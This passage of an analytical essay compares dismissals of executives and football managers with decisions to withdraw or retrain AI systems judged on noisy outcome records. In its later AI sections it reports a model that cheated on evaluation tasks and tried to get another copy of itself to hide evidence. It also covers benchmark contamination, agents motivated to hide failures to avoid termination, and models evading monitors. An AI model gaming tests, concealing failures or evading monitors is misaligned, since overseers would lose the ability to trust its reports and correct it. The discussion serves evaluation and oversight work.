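But a pure incentive contract could produce much the same pattern. In DeMarzo and Sannikov's basic model, promised value responds equally strongly to results throughout a career, and older successes stop counting once promised value reaches the payment boundary. The evidence therefore rules out one version of the selection account, but it doesn't show that boards dismiss executives to select better ones.

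### Downturns that executives did not cause

Boards could avoid some false dismissals by comparing a firm with others in its industry. Van Ours (2026), in *Dust in the Wind*, cites Jenter and Kanaan (2015) as showing that boards fired some chief executives after bad performance that the executives could not control. Fee, Hadlock, Huang and Pierce (2018) challenged this evidence. The results of any such test depend on which departures researchers count as dismissals, and Jenter and Lewellen's figures show how much that choice can matter.

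Even if boards fire executives after industry slumps, they may have good reasons. A lasting slump can justify dismissal, as in the model of DeMarzo, Fishman and colleagues, and it may also require an executive with different skills. A study would have to separate passing shocks from lasting ones to show that boards are punishing bad luck.

### Why boards fire so few executives

Taylor (2010) tried to explain the low rate of forced departures by estimating a model of how boards decide whether to fire a chief executive. He chose values for the model's unknown quantities, such as the cost of replacing an executive, so that simulated careers resembled real ones. He found that boards fire fewer executives than would be best for shareholders, mainly because of entrenchment, which covers anything that protects executives inefficiently, such as friendships with directors or defences against takeovers.

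Lyman, in *Reputation, Entrenchment, and Dynamic Managerial Incentives*, adds hidden action to Taylor's model. The data cover 3,627 North American firms from 1994 to 2019. About 3% of chief executives are forced out each year, and forced departures make up 1,260 of the 5,005 in the sample. Lyman assumes that:

- an executive's quality never changes, and at first neither side knows it;
- the executive can secretly divert money, is risk-neutral and has limited liability;
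- the board commits to a contract that covers both pay and dismissal;
- executives retire at random, whatever the firm's results;
- firing an executive costs the firm money and also has a personal cost for the board, which represents entrenchment;
- successors come from the same population as their predecessors.

The estimates imply that, at a firm of median size, an executive at the 95th percentile of quality generates $155 million a year more than one at the 5th. The weaker executive therefore generates about $78 million a year less than an average replacement would. A board that knew this would keep the weaker executive only if it thought replacing them would be very costly.

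But boards learn slowly. Lyman estimates that 40% of the initial uncertainty about an executive remains after 15 years. If this refers to the variance of the board's estimate, the model's formula implies that two thirds remains after five years. If a board then replaced everyone it rated below average, about 30% of those it replaced would actually be above average. If it replaced only the lowest-rated 5%, that share would fall to roughly 8%, but the board would keep nine out of ten below-average executives. A low dismissal rate can therefore protect good executives even if boards choose it for bad reasons.

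Slow learning also means that executives can earn a lot by being lucky. In Lyman's model, about a quarter of the executives at the 90th percentile of pay are worse than the average replacement.

Entrenchment raises pay because it weakens the threat of dismissal, so firms rely more on performance pay. Lyman estimates that average pay would fall by 9.1% without entrenchment. The marginal effect of entrenchment on pay is $907,000 a year for executives in the top fifth of quality and $45,000 for those in the bottom fifth. Making boards more independent would not help much, because the effective cost of replacing an executive is only about 15% higher at firms with less independent boards.

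These estimates depend heavily on the assumption that retirement has nothing to do with results. Lyman reports a test that supports this assumption, but Jenter and Lewellen find that "voluntary" departures become much more common after bad results. If some of those retirements are really dismissals, boards fire more than 3% of executives a year and are less entrenched than the model implies. Their findings also conflict with the assumption that quality is fixed. If a bad match can recover, as in Vasama's model, waiting to fire an executive is less wasteful.

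In *Information, Incentives, and CEO Replacement* on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, Xiaojing Meng notes that Taylor's estimates suggest that boards of large firms fire more executives than is best for shareholders at the time. The result is not statistically significant.

Meng offers a model that could explain it. All executives are equally able, and each privately knows how good their project is. An executive with a good project can claim that success will be difficult in order to get a larger bonus. If the board commits to replacing anyone who reports a bad project, it can pay executives with good projects less. Each replacement is wasteful when it happens, but the policy is profitable overall.

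### Bad luck in football

Football matches have few goals, so the better team often fails to win. Researchers use two benchmarks to separate performance from luck. One is the number of points a club could expect before a match, calculated from bookmakers' odds. If the odds imply a 50% chance of a win (3 points) and a 25% chance of a draw (1 point), its expected points are 1.75.

The other is expected goals, which analysts calculate after a match by estimating the probability that an average player would have scored from each shot, given factors such as the distance and angle to the goal. A club that loses 1–0 but had the better chances may therefore have earned more "expected points" than its opponent.

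Van Ours (2025), in *For What It's Worth*, applies both benchmarks to 264 mid-season manager replacements in the top divisions of England, France, Germany, Italy and Spain from 2017/18 to 2024/25. For each point by which a club fell short of bookmakers' expectations over the season, the replacement rate was 39% higher in England and 63% higher in Germany, with the other three leagues in between.

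The actual results of the last three matches also affected the replacement rate in all five leagues. Expected points from the same matches had a significant effect only in Germany, and that effect disappeared when van Ours used four matches instead of three. He concludes that clubs show outcome bias, which means judging a decision or a person by results that partly reflect chance.

The conclusion is plausible, but the two measures do not cleanly separate luck from skill. Bookmakers already take recent performances into account, as van Ours notes. Expected goals ignore who takes the shot, so actual results may give directors information about the team that expected goals leave out.

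*Outcome Bias Under Pressure* (Jedelhauser, Flepp and colleagues, 2024) uses injuries to opponents' players as a measure of luck. Managers have no influence over the health of other teams, whereas injuries at their own club may be partly their fault, for example because training is too intense. The study covers 149 dismissals in the same five leagues from 2016/17 to 2020/21. For each club, it counts the key players opponents have been missing so far in the season and subtracts the league median.

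The average chance of dismissal after a match was about 1%. A one-standard-deviation improvement in luck, or about 1.6 more injured opponents, reduced that chance by 0.28 percentage points. When Jedelhauser and colleagues separated bad luck from good, only bad luck had a significant effect. They report that a one-standard-deviation increase in bad luck raised the risk of dismissal by about 52%, but their coefficient and standard deviation give about 36%.

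Bad luck raised a manager's risk of dismissal more when the club was under pressure. Facing one fewer injured opposing player than the median club raised the risk by about 0.5 percentage points if the club was level with last season's final position, and by 1.3 points if it was five places lower. Jedelhauser and colleagues suggest that pressure distracts directors and makes them worse at allowing for luck.

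How the injuries affect the decision is less clear. The regressions also control for the percentage of matches won, so the injuries must influence directors other than by reducing the number of wins, perhaps by turning draws into defeats or narrow defeats into heavy ones.

Clubs near the bottom of the table may also have a rational reason to take risks. *Dust in the Wind* assumes that managers' abilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and that a club earns nothing if its manager's ability is below some minimum. Suppose the minimum is 0.6 and the current manager's ability is 0.55. A new manager's ability would average only 0.5 but would have a 40% chance of reaching the minimum, so the club should replace the current manager despite their above-average ability.

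This model can explain why clubs in trouble dismiss more managers, but not why opponents' injuries affect those decisions, because a manager who had bad luck is probably better than the results suggest.

### Results after a dismissal

Results usually improve after a club changes its manager, but they would often have improved anyway because of regression to the mean. Suppose a club wins 35% of its matches and draws 25%, so it averages 1.3 points per match. If it dismisses the manager after three matches without a win, it will have averaged about 0.4 points in those matches. Its results should improve by about 0.9 points per match even if the new manager is no better.

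Van Ours finds such an improvement in the five-league study. When clubs replaced the 223 managers who had won no more points in the previous three matches than expected goals implied, results improved by between 0.24 points per match in France and 0.42 in Germany. For the other 41 managers, the change was significant only in Germany.

However, when the clubs replaced their managers, they were on average between 3.9 and 5.2 points behind the bookmakers' expectations, depending on the league, and they were still about as far behind at the end of the season. After the replacement, then, they did about as well as expected. This is consistent with regression to the mean, but the study has no comparison group of similar clubs that kept their managers.

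Flepp and Franck (2021), in *The Performance Effects of Wise and Unwise Managerial Dismissals*, use expected goals to separate "wise" dismissals, which follow poor play, from "unwise" ones, which follow bad luck. Wise dismissals improved later results relative to clubs that had similar records but kept their managers, while unwise ones did not. This is the most direct evidence that some football managers are dismissed because of bad luck.

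A smaller study of the Dutch top division reaches the opposite conclusion. Jeeninga (2023), in *The causes and consequences of in-season wise and unwise coach changes*, applies the same approach to 34 changes of coach and finds a significant benefit only when the club's expected goals implied a higher place in the table than it held. The study deserves much less weight than Flepp and Franck's because it is a bachelor's thesis with few cases, and its measure of expected goals treats every shot on target by a team as equally likely to go in. Still, it suggests that the result may depend on how researchers measure luck.

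*Dust in the Wind* studies 31 replacements over seven seasons in the same Dutch league. Van Ours compares them with cases in which the same club had an equally disappointing run in another season but kept its manager. Results improved by a similar amount in both groups, which suggests that the replacements did not cause the improvement. Unlike in the five-league study, poor play mattered as much as poor results in explaining who lost the job.

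Business studies have found similar results. Van Ours cites a meta-analysis by Hilger and colleagues (2013) of 91 studies on the causes and consequences of top executives' dismissals from 1960 to 2010. It finds that the average effect of changing managers on performance is not distinguishable from zero.

### The missing counterfactual

To identify a false dismissal with certainty, a researcher would need to know how the manager would have done by staying, which nobody can observe. The manager's later jobs are poor evidence of this. A football manager may soon find another club, but with different players. Chief executives seldom get a second chance, and more than 95% of the managers in Lyman's sample have held only one such post.

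Comparing clubs with similar records helps, but directors usually know more than researchers do. Suppose ten clubs have had equally bad runs, and the directors of five know that the players no longer listen to the manager. Those five clubs dismiss their managers, and the other five keep theirs. If all ten clubs then recover equally well, a researcher might conclude that the dismissals achieved nothing. But the five clubs that changed managers might have continued to do badly if they hadn't.

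Using the same club in another season as the comparison does not solve this problem, because the club may have had a good reason to keep its manager that time. The squads also differ between seasons.

Even a perfect comparison of averages would not show how many dismissals were mistakes or which managers should have stayed. If half of all replacements earn their club 0.3 more points per match and the other half earn 0.3 fewer, the average effect is zero even though half the dismissals were mistakes.

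False retentions are also hard to count. A club that keeps a poor manager never finds out how a successor would have done.

### Incentives or selection

Only the selection account predicts that successors will be better on average. The main findings fit the two accounts as follows:

| Finding | Incentives | Selection |
|---|---|---|
| Departures are more common after bad results (Jenter and Lewellen) | Fits | Fits |
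| Boards respond to new results almost as strongly in the tenth year as at the start (Jenter and Lewellen) | Fits | Fits only if ability changes |
| Executives with longer tenure are better on average (Lyman) | Does not follow if all are equally able | Fits |
| Results improve more after dismissals for poor play than at similar clubs that kept their managers (Flepp and Franck) | Fits only if the old manager had stopped trying | Fits |
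| Dismissals after bad luck bring no such benefit (Flepp and Franck) | Fits | Suggests mistakes |
| Injuries to opponents affect dismissals (Jedelhauser and colleagues) | Poor fit | Poor fit |

The finding about tenure is weaker than it looks, because Lyman estimates executives' quality from the same profits that influence dismissals. An executive who was merely lucky would seem able and also keep the job. Lyman warns that such simple estimates are likely to be biased.

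The benefit of wise dismissals is the strongest evidence for selection, although it does not entirely rule out incentives. In Spear and Wang's model, the successor works harder than the predecessor because the successor has more to lose, so results would improve even if the two had the same ability.

The finding about injuries is hard to explain under either account, because directors could easily have allowed for them. An opponent's missing striker is not evidence of the manager's effort or ability, so a board concerned with either should ignore the effect on results. Outcome bias and pressure from supporters are both better explanations. Van Ours suggests that directors get credit if results improve after a change and are forgiven if results do not improve, but are blamed if they keep the manager and results get worse.

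None of these studies measures the main benefit of dismissal in the incentive account, which is the extra effort managers make beforehand because they could lose their jobs. A club that dismisses an unlucky manager may gain nothing afterwards, but the threat may have made that manager and others work harder all season. To test this, researchers would need to compare effort under strict and lenient dismissal rules, where the rule a manager faces is unrelated to the manager's ability.

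## Judging AI systems by their outcome records

When an AI system produces bad results, the company running it can withdraw it, roll it back to an earlier version or retrain it. Even if the system never resists, the company has to decide from an outcome record that depends partly on chance, so it will sometimes withdraw a sound system or keep a faulty one.

### When the agent is the provider

The contract model fits most closely when the agent is the firm that sells access to the AI. *Anytime Contracts for AI Services* (Velasevic, Saig and Mazumdar, 2026) studies a client who pays for a high-quality model while the provider can secretly send requests to a cheaper one. Both models sometimes fail, so one bad answer is only weak evidence that the provider used the cheaper model. The client can leave at any time, and the provider doesn't know what will prompt the client to leave.

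Some natural contracts fail in this setting. On one coding leaderboard, Claude Opus 4.1 solved 61% of tasks and Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 50%, but Opus cost about 3.4 times as much. Suppose the client pays per success and leaves after the first one. The provider then collects one payment whichever model it uses, after an average of 1.6 attempts with Opus or 2 with Sonnet. If a Sonnet attempt costs 1 unit, the expected cost is 5.5 units with Opus and 2 with Sonnet, so the provider will use Sonnet. Paying only for an unbroken run of successes also fails, because a client who leaves after the first failure never pays.

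Velasevic and colleagues show that a simple rule works no matter when the client leaves. The client pays a fixed sum if the record so far is at least as likely under the good model as under the cheap one, and otherwise pays nothing. With Opus and Sonnet, the provider needs at least 56 successes in 100 tasks to be paid. No contract that works for every permitted way of leaving has a lower maximum payment.

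A provider that always uses Opus can still miss the target through bad luck. To limit this risk, the client can withhold payment only if the record is more than 20 times as likely under Sonnet as under Opus. An honest provider then goes unpaid at most 5% of the time, no matter how often the client checks the record or when it leaves. After 100 tasks, the target falls from 56 successes to 49. The client has to offer a larger payment because the more lenient rule also makes a cheating provider more likely to be paid.

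The leaderboard has only 50 tasks, so luck alone could easily produce an 11-point gap between two equally good models. A client who based a contract on that gap might be testing for a difference that doesn't exist.

### When the agent is the AI system

The threat of dismissal motivates people because they would lose future pay. An AI system may place no value on continuing to run, in which case the threat of withdrawal gives it no reason to work harder. Dismissal is then only a way to select better systems, so the company never has to carry out a wasteful dismissal to keep its threats credible. Retraining can still change how the system behaves, whether or not the system cares about being retrained.

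An employer with 1,000 sales agents can dismiss the ten worst, but a company running 1,000 copies of one model has, in effect, a single agent. Its record grows quickly because all the copies add to it. Every decision also applies to all the copies, so wrongly dismissing the model takes a sound system away from every user, and wrongly keeping it leaves the same fault in every copy. Comparing the copies with each other would not reveal a fault they share, although comparing them with a different model on the same tasks could show whether the tasks were unusually hard.

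After an update, a system's earlier record is weaker evidence of its reliability. Suppose a developer thinks an update to a system with a clean record has a 5% chance of introducing a fault that causes one failure per 1,000 runs. The old record cannot reduce that 5%, however long it is. After 1,000 clean runs of the new version, the probability of the fault falls to about 2%, and after 3,000 to about 0.3%.

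A firm that dismisses a manager usually hires someone untried, but a company that rolls back an update to an AI system returns to a version whose record it already knows. That record remains a good guide as long as people still use the system in the same way.

### A contract for personal AI agents

*Incentive-Responsive Agents* (Su, 2026) applies a principal-agent model to personal AI agents that keep an account, a memory and a stream of tasks over long periods. The agent earns a bonus for each verified success. After a verified failure, the bonuses stop for good, which has the same effect on the agent as dismissal.

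In this model, the agent works hard only if its discount factor δ, the weight it gives to the next period's payoff, is high enough. Su treats δ as something designers can choose. An agent has future payoffs to lose only if its memory and record survive from one task to the next.

In the one-period example from the start, an agent succeeds with probability 0.8 by working, at a cost of 1, and with probability 0.3 by shirking. If the bonus is 1.5 and the principal checks every result, the agent expects a net 0.2 per period from working and 0.45 from shirking. Su's formula implies that the agent works if δ is at least (0.45 − 0.2)/0.45, or about 0.56.

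The proof behind this formula assumes that an agent who works keeps the bonuses forever and one who shirks always loses them. But an agent who works fails one time in five, and one who shirks gets away with it three times in ten. Allowing for both, the agent works only if

δ × (0.8 − 0.3) × 0.2/(1 − 0.8δ) ≥ 0.45 − 0.2.

The fraction is the value of the relationship to an agent who works but might still lose it through bad luck. The condition requires δ to be at least 0.83, so Su's formula understates how much the agent must value the future.

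Su's evidence gives little support to this part of the theory. In a simulation, removing the agent's stake in continuing changed the return on resources by only 0.1%. Su explains that the simulated bonuses were already large enough to motivate effort, so the simulation did not test the theorem.

Su also gave real language models 60 tasks, with and without a message that their bonus and "continued employment" depended on success. The success rate was 87% with the message and 90% without it, a difference that chance could easily explain. The result is weak evidence, because only the 15 scheduling tasks were hard enough to leave room for improvement and the models faced no real consequences.

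Changing the resources had a clearer effect. When Su sent the more valuable tasks to a stronger model with a larger thinking budget and allowed a retry after failure, success on the scheduling tasks rose from 60% to 100%, while costs across all tasks rose almost fivefold. The gain came from better resources rather than a threat, but the experiment cannot separate the effect of the stronger model from that of the retry.

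Su warns that giving an agent a stake in continued operation also gives it a reason to avoid termination. A capable agent could then learn to protect itself, for example by hiding its failures. Su recommends giving new agents little authority, checking their work through several independent channels and keeping them easy to reset. Creating a stake in survival doesn't seem worth the risk, since companies can replace or retrain a system without one and there is little evidence that it improves the system's work.

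### How many runs a decision takes

If a system's true failure rate is p, the probability that it completes n independent runs without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ, or roughly e^(−np). This probability falls to 5% when np is about 3, so a clean record rules out failure rates above about 3/n with 95% confidence.

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean runs needed | Time at 10,000 runs a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 43 minutes |
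| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 3 days |
| 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 300 days |
| 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 8 years |

Requiring a clean record leads to many false dismissals. A system that fails on average once in 100,000 runs has a tenth of the failure rate allowed by a limit of 1 in 10,000, yet it has a 26% chance of failing at least once in 30,000 runs. Allowing one failure reduces the risk of dismissing it to 8%, but the company then needs about 47,000 runs for the same protection against false retention.

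Telling two failure rates apart also takes many runs. To distinguish a 1% rate from a 2% rate with a 5% chance of error each way, a company needs about 1,550 runs. It would expect 15 or 16 failures from the better system and 31 from the worse one. It should withdraw the system if it sees 22 or more failures. Wald's sequential test would need about 850 runs on average for the better system and 680 for the worse one. Distinguishing 1 in 10,000 from 2 in 10,000 takes about 158,000 runs with a fixed-length test.

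### Repeated prompts and new conditions

These figures assume the runs are independent. Suppose a company gets its 30,000 runs by giving a system each of 300 prompts 100 times. If every prompt always produces the same result, the company has only 300 independent observations, and a record with no failures rules out failure rates above 1 in 100 instead of 1 in 10,000.

Usually the correlation is weaker. If the company runs each prompt m times and results on the same prompt have a correlation of ρ, a standard approximation for the equivalent number of independent runs is the total divided by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With 100 runs per prompt and a correlation of 0.1, the 30,000 runs are equivalent to about 2,750 independent ones, and the limit is roughly 1 in 900. With ten runs per prompt and the same correlation, distinguishing a 1% failure rate from 2% takes about 2,950 runs instead of 1,550.

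Test conditions must also match actual use. If the tests leave out a kind of task that makes up 1% of real use, the system could fail at every such task, so no number of successful test runs can guarantee an overall failure rate below 1%. Even if it failed at only 5% of these untested tasks, a system that failed once in 10,000 test runs would fail about six times in 10,000 in use.

*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes how much a change of setting can affect an AI agent's performance. Anthropic had its model Claude run a vending machine in the company's offices. It lost money at first but did much better after Anthropic improved the model and its oversight. At the *Wall Street Journal*'s headquarters, the same improved system lost over $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish. Users in both places found it easy to manipulate. Gardhouse and colleagues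 argue that the EU's AI Act relies on the assumption that a system's risks stay fairly stable after release, which is doubtful for agents that act on their own in new settings.

### Tests that reject good work and pass bad work

Sample-size calculations also assume that someone can tell a success from a failure. In SWE-bench Verified, a widely used coding benchmark, models try to fix problems from real software projects, and hidden tests check their solutions. For OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), software engineers examined 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems, chosen because the o3 model did not solve them consistently.

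They found serious flaws in 59.4% of these problems. Some tests required a particular function name that the problem description never mentioned, so they rejected working solutions. Others checked for features that the description didn't ask for. A developer who blamed the model for these failures might wrongly dismiss it.

The flawed problems make up about 16% of the benchmark, so a system that solved everything else would score about 84%. Yet GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks OpenAI considered almost impossible. On one of them, the hidden tests required a parameter the description did not mention, and the model's written reasoning included information about that parameter from the software's release notes. Every leading model OpenAI tested could reproduce details of some problems or their solutions from its training data. Such successes can lead to false retention, because the model may do worse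 on problems outside its training data.

OpenAI therefore recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but later withdrew that recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that a review led by AI agents found 200 broken tasks out of 731, while human engineers found 249. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* describes a separate audit of the full set, which found that 15% to 24% of the tasks were unsolvable or had overly narrow tests.

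The errors here also go in both directions. The human reviewers judged that incomplete tests, which can pass unfinished work, were the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the ranking service Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories. The pass rate of leading models rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If only 70% of the tasks are sound, at least 10 percentage points of the latest figure must come from passes on broken tasks.

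Even small grading errors mean that a company needs many more runs to tell two systems apart. Suppose a test rejects 2% of correct results and passes 20% of failures. Systems with true failure rates of 1% and 2% then appear to fail about 2.8% and 3.6% of the time. Telling them apart takes about 5,400 runs, instead of 1,550 with perfect grading, and is possible only if the company knows the test's error rates. If it doesn't, an observed failure rate of 2.8% could come from a system that fails 1% of the time or from a perfectly graded system that fails 2.8% of the time, and more runs would not show which.

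### How to score a model that cheats

In June 2026, the evaluation organisation METR tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the time a skilled person would need for tasks at which the model succeeds half the time. But Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same basic setup. For example, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

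METR (2026) calculated the time horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | – |

METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measure of Sol's capabilities. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it* notes that only five of the suite's 228 tasks take 16 hours or more. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had earlier scored at least 16 hours, so Sol ranks either below it or far above it, depending on the scoring rule.

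Adding longer tasks would narrow the confidence intervals but would not settle how to score cheating. A manager deciding whether to trust Sol with a job should count cheating as failure, because Sol did not do the work as instructed. Someone assessing how dangerous the model could be has to consider that it might have solved some of the tasks it cheated on without cheating. A surprisingly good result can be a reason to look more closely at how it was achieved, as it is with fund managers who take hidden risks.

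METR concluded from benchmark scores from OpenAI and the general trend in AI capabilities that Sol was probably not far ahead of other leading models. The time-horizon figures alone could not have supported that conclusion.

### Forecasting failures that have not happened yet

A pass-or-fail record does not show which successes were near failures. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, get more information from each test by estimating the probability that a query produces a harmful output. A query might produce a safe answer a hundred times in a row and still have a one in 10,000 chance of producing a harmful one.

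Jones and colleagues measure how quickly the probability of a harmful output rises across the ten riskiest test queries, then assume that the pattern continues. Suppose the riskiest query in 100 produces a harmful output with probability 10⁻⁶, and the riskiest in 1,000 with probability 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. If it shrinks by a third again with each tenfold increase in queries, the riskiest query in 10,000 will have a probability of about 0.2%, and the riskiest in 100,000 about 1.7%. A company could therefore expect harmful outputs at that scale even if its 1,000 test queries produced none.

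In tests on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to forecast the highest risk among 90,000. Their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across a wider range of sample sizes, 72% of forecasts were that close, and 34% were too low. A factor of ten is a wide margin for deciding whether to release a system, but a pass-or-fail record with no failures would give no estimate.

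The method assumes that test queries come from the same population as real ones, so it would not have predicted the live fish. Jones and colleagues tested it on models from 2024. In most experiments, they measured the probability of particular words or sentences as a stand-in for useful instructions.

Other techniques estimate rare risks by deliberately provoking many failures. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) points out that this can be dangerous if the failures are severe. It instead trains agents so that their performance on a small set of tasks gives a good forecast of the worst case in a much larger set. A failure that can be forecast still does harm if it happens, but the developer has a better chance of withdrawing the system beforehand.

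### When the record is enough

Outcome records work well when failures are frequent, visible and reversible. Suppose an AI system sorts 10,000 customer emails a day, and staff quickly notice and correct any it sends to the wrong department. The company can tell a 1% error rate from a 2% rate in less than four hours. If the rate is 2%, the system misdirects about 31 emails in that time. If the company then goes back to the old version by mistake, it can restore the new one the next day.

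An outcome record gives the clearest evidence of an irreversible failure only after the damage is done. Testing before release helps because withholding a model is easier to reverse than the harm it might do. Suppose a developer shelves a release because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. If the tests were too harsh, the developer loses time and revenue but can still retest the model and release it later.

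Hidden failures are harder to judge, because a clean record can mean either that the system behaves well or that nobody has noticed its misbehaviour. Suppose a developer retrains a system that misbehaved in 1% of runs. The developer thinks there is a 60% chance that the retraining worked, a 30% chance that it changed nothing, and a 10% chance that the system now misbehaves only where the monitors cannot detect it. After 500 clean runs, the developer can almost rule out that nothing changed. The chance that the retraining worked rises to about 85%, and the chance of hidden misbehaviour rises to about 14%. The developer cannot tell these two possibilities apart by observing more clean runs.

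Direct evidence about behaviour can lower the estimated chance of hidden misbehaviour. If the developer examines the system's reasoning and activity logs with a method that would detect hidden misbehaviour 80% of the time, and finds none, the chance falls from 14% to about 3%. Inspections similarly let a principal rely less on noisy results. A single log can also show why a system succeeded. GPT-5.2's reasoning, for example, revealed that it knew about the release notes.

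METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had detected and reported Sol's misbehaviour, which included trying to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence. This suggested that OpenAI would also notice more dangerous tendencies. METR added that it could become more worried if future models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection.

The model's written reasoning is useful evidence partly because OpenAI does not train the model to make that reasoning look good. If it did, the model could learn to leave signs of misbehaviour out of its reasoning while continuing to misbehave.

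Outside evaluators also depend on developers for access. METR says that to check whether models are merely getting better at evading monitors, evaluators need deep access to a company's internal systems, which ordinary tests before release do not provide. OpenAI gave METR the model's raw reasoning and information about internal incidents, but had the legal right to block conclusions based on non-public information. METR says it did not change its conclusions in response to OpenAI's review, and it cautions the public against treating the evaluation as formal oversight.
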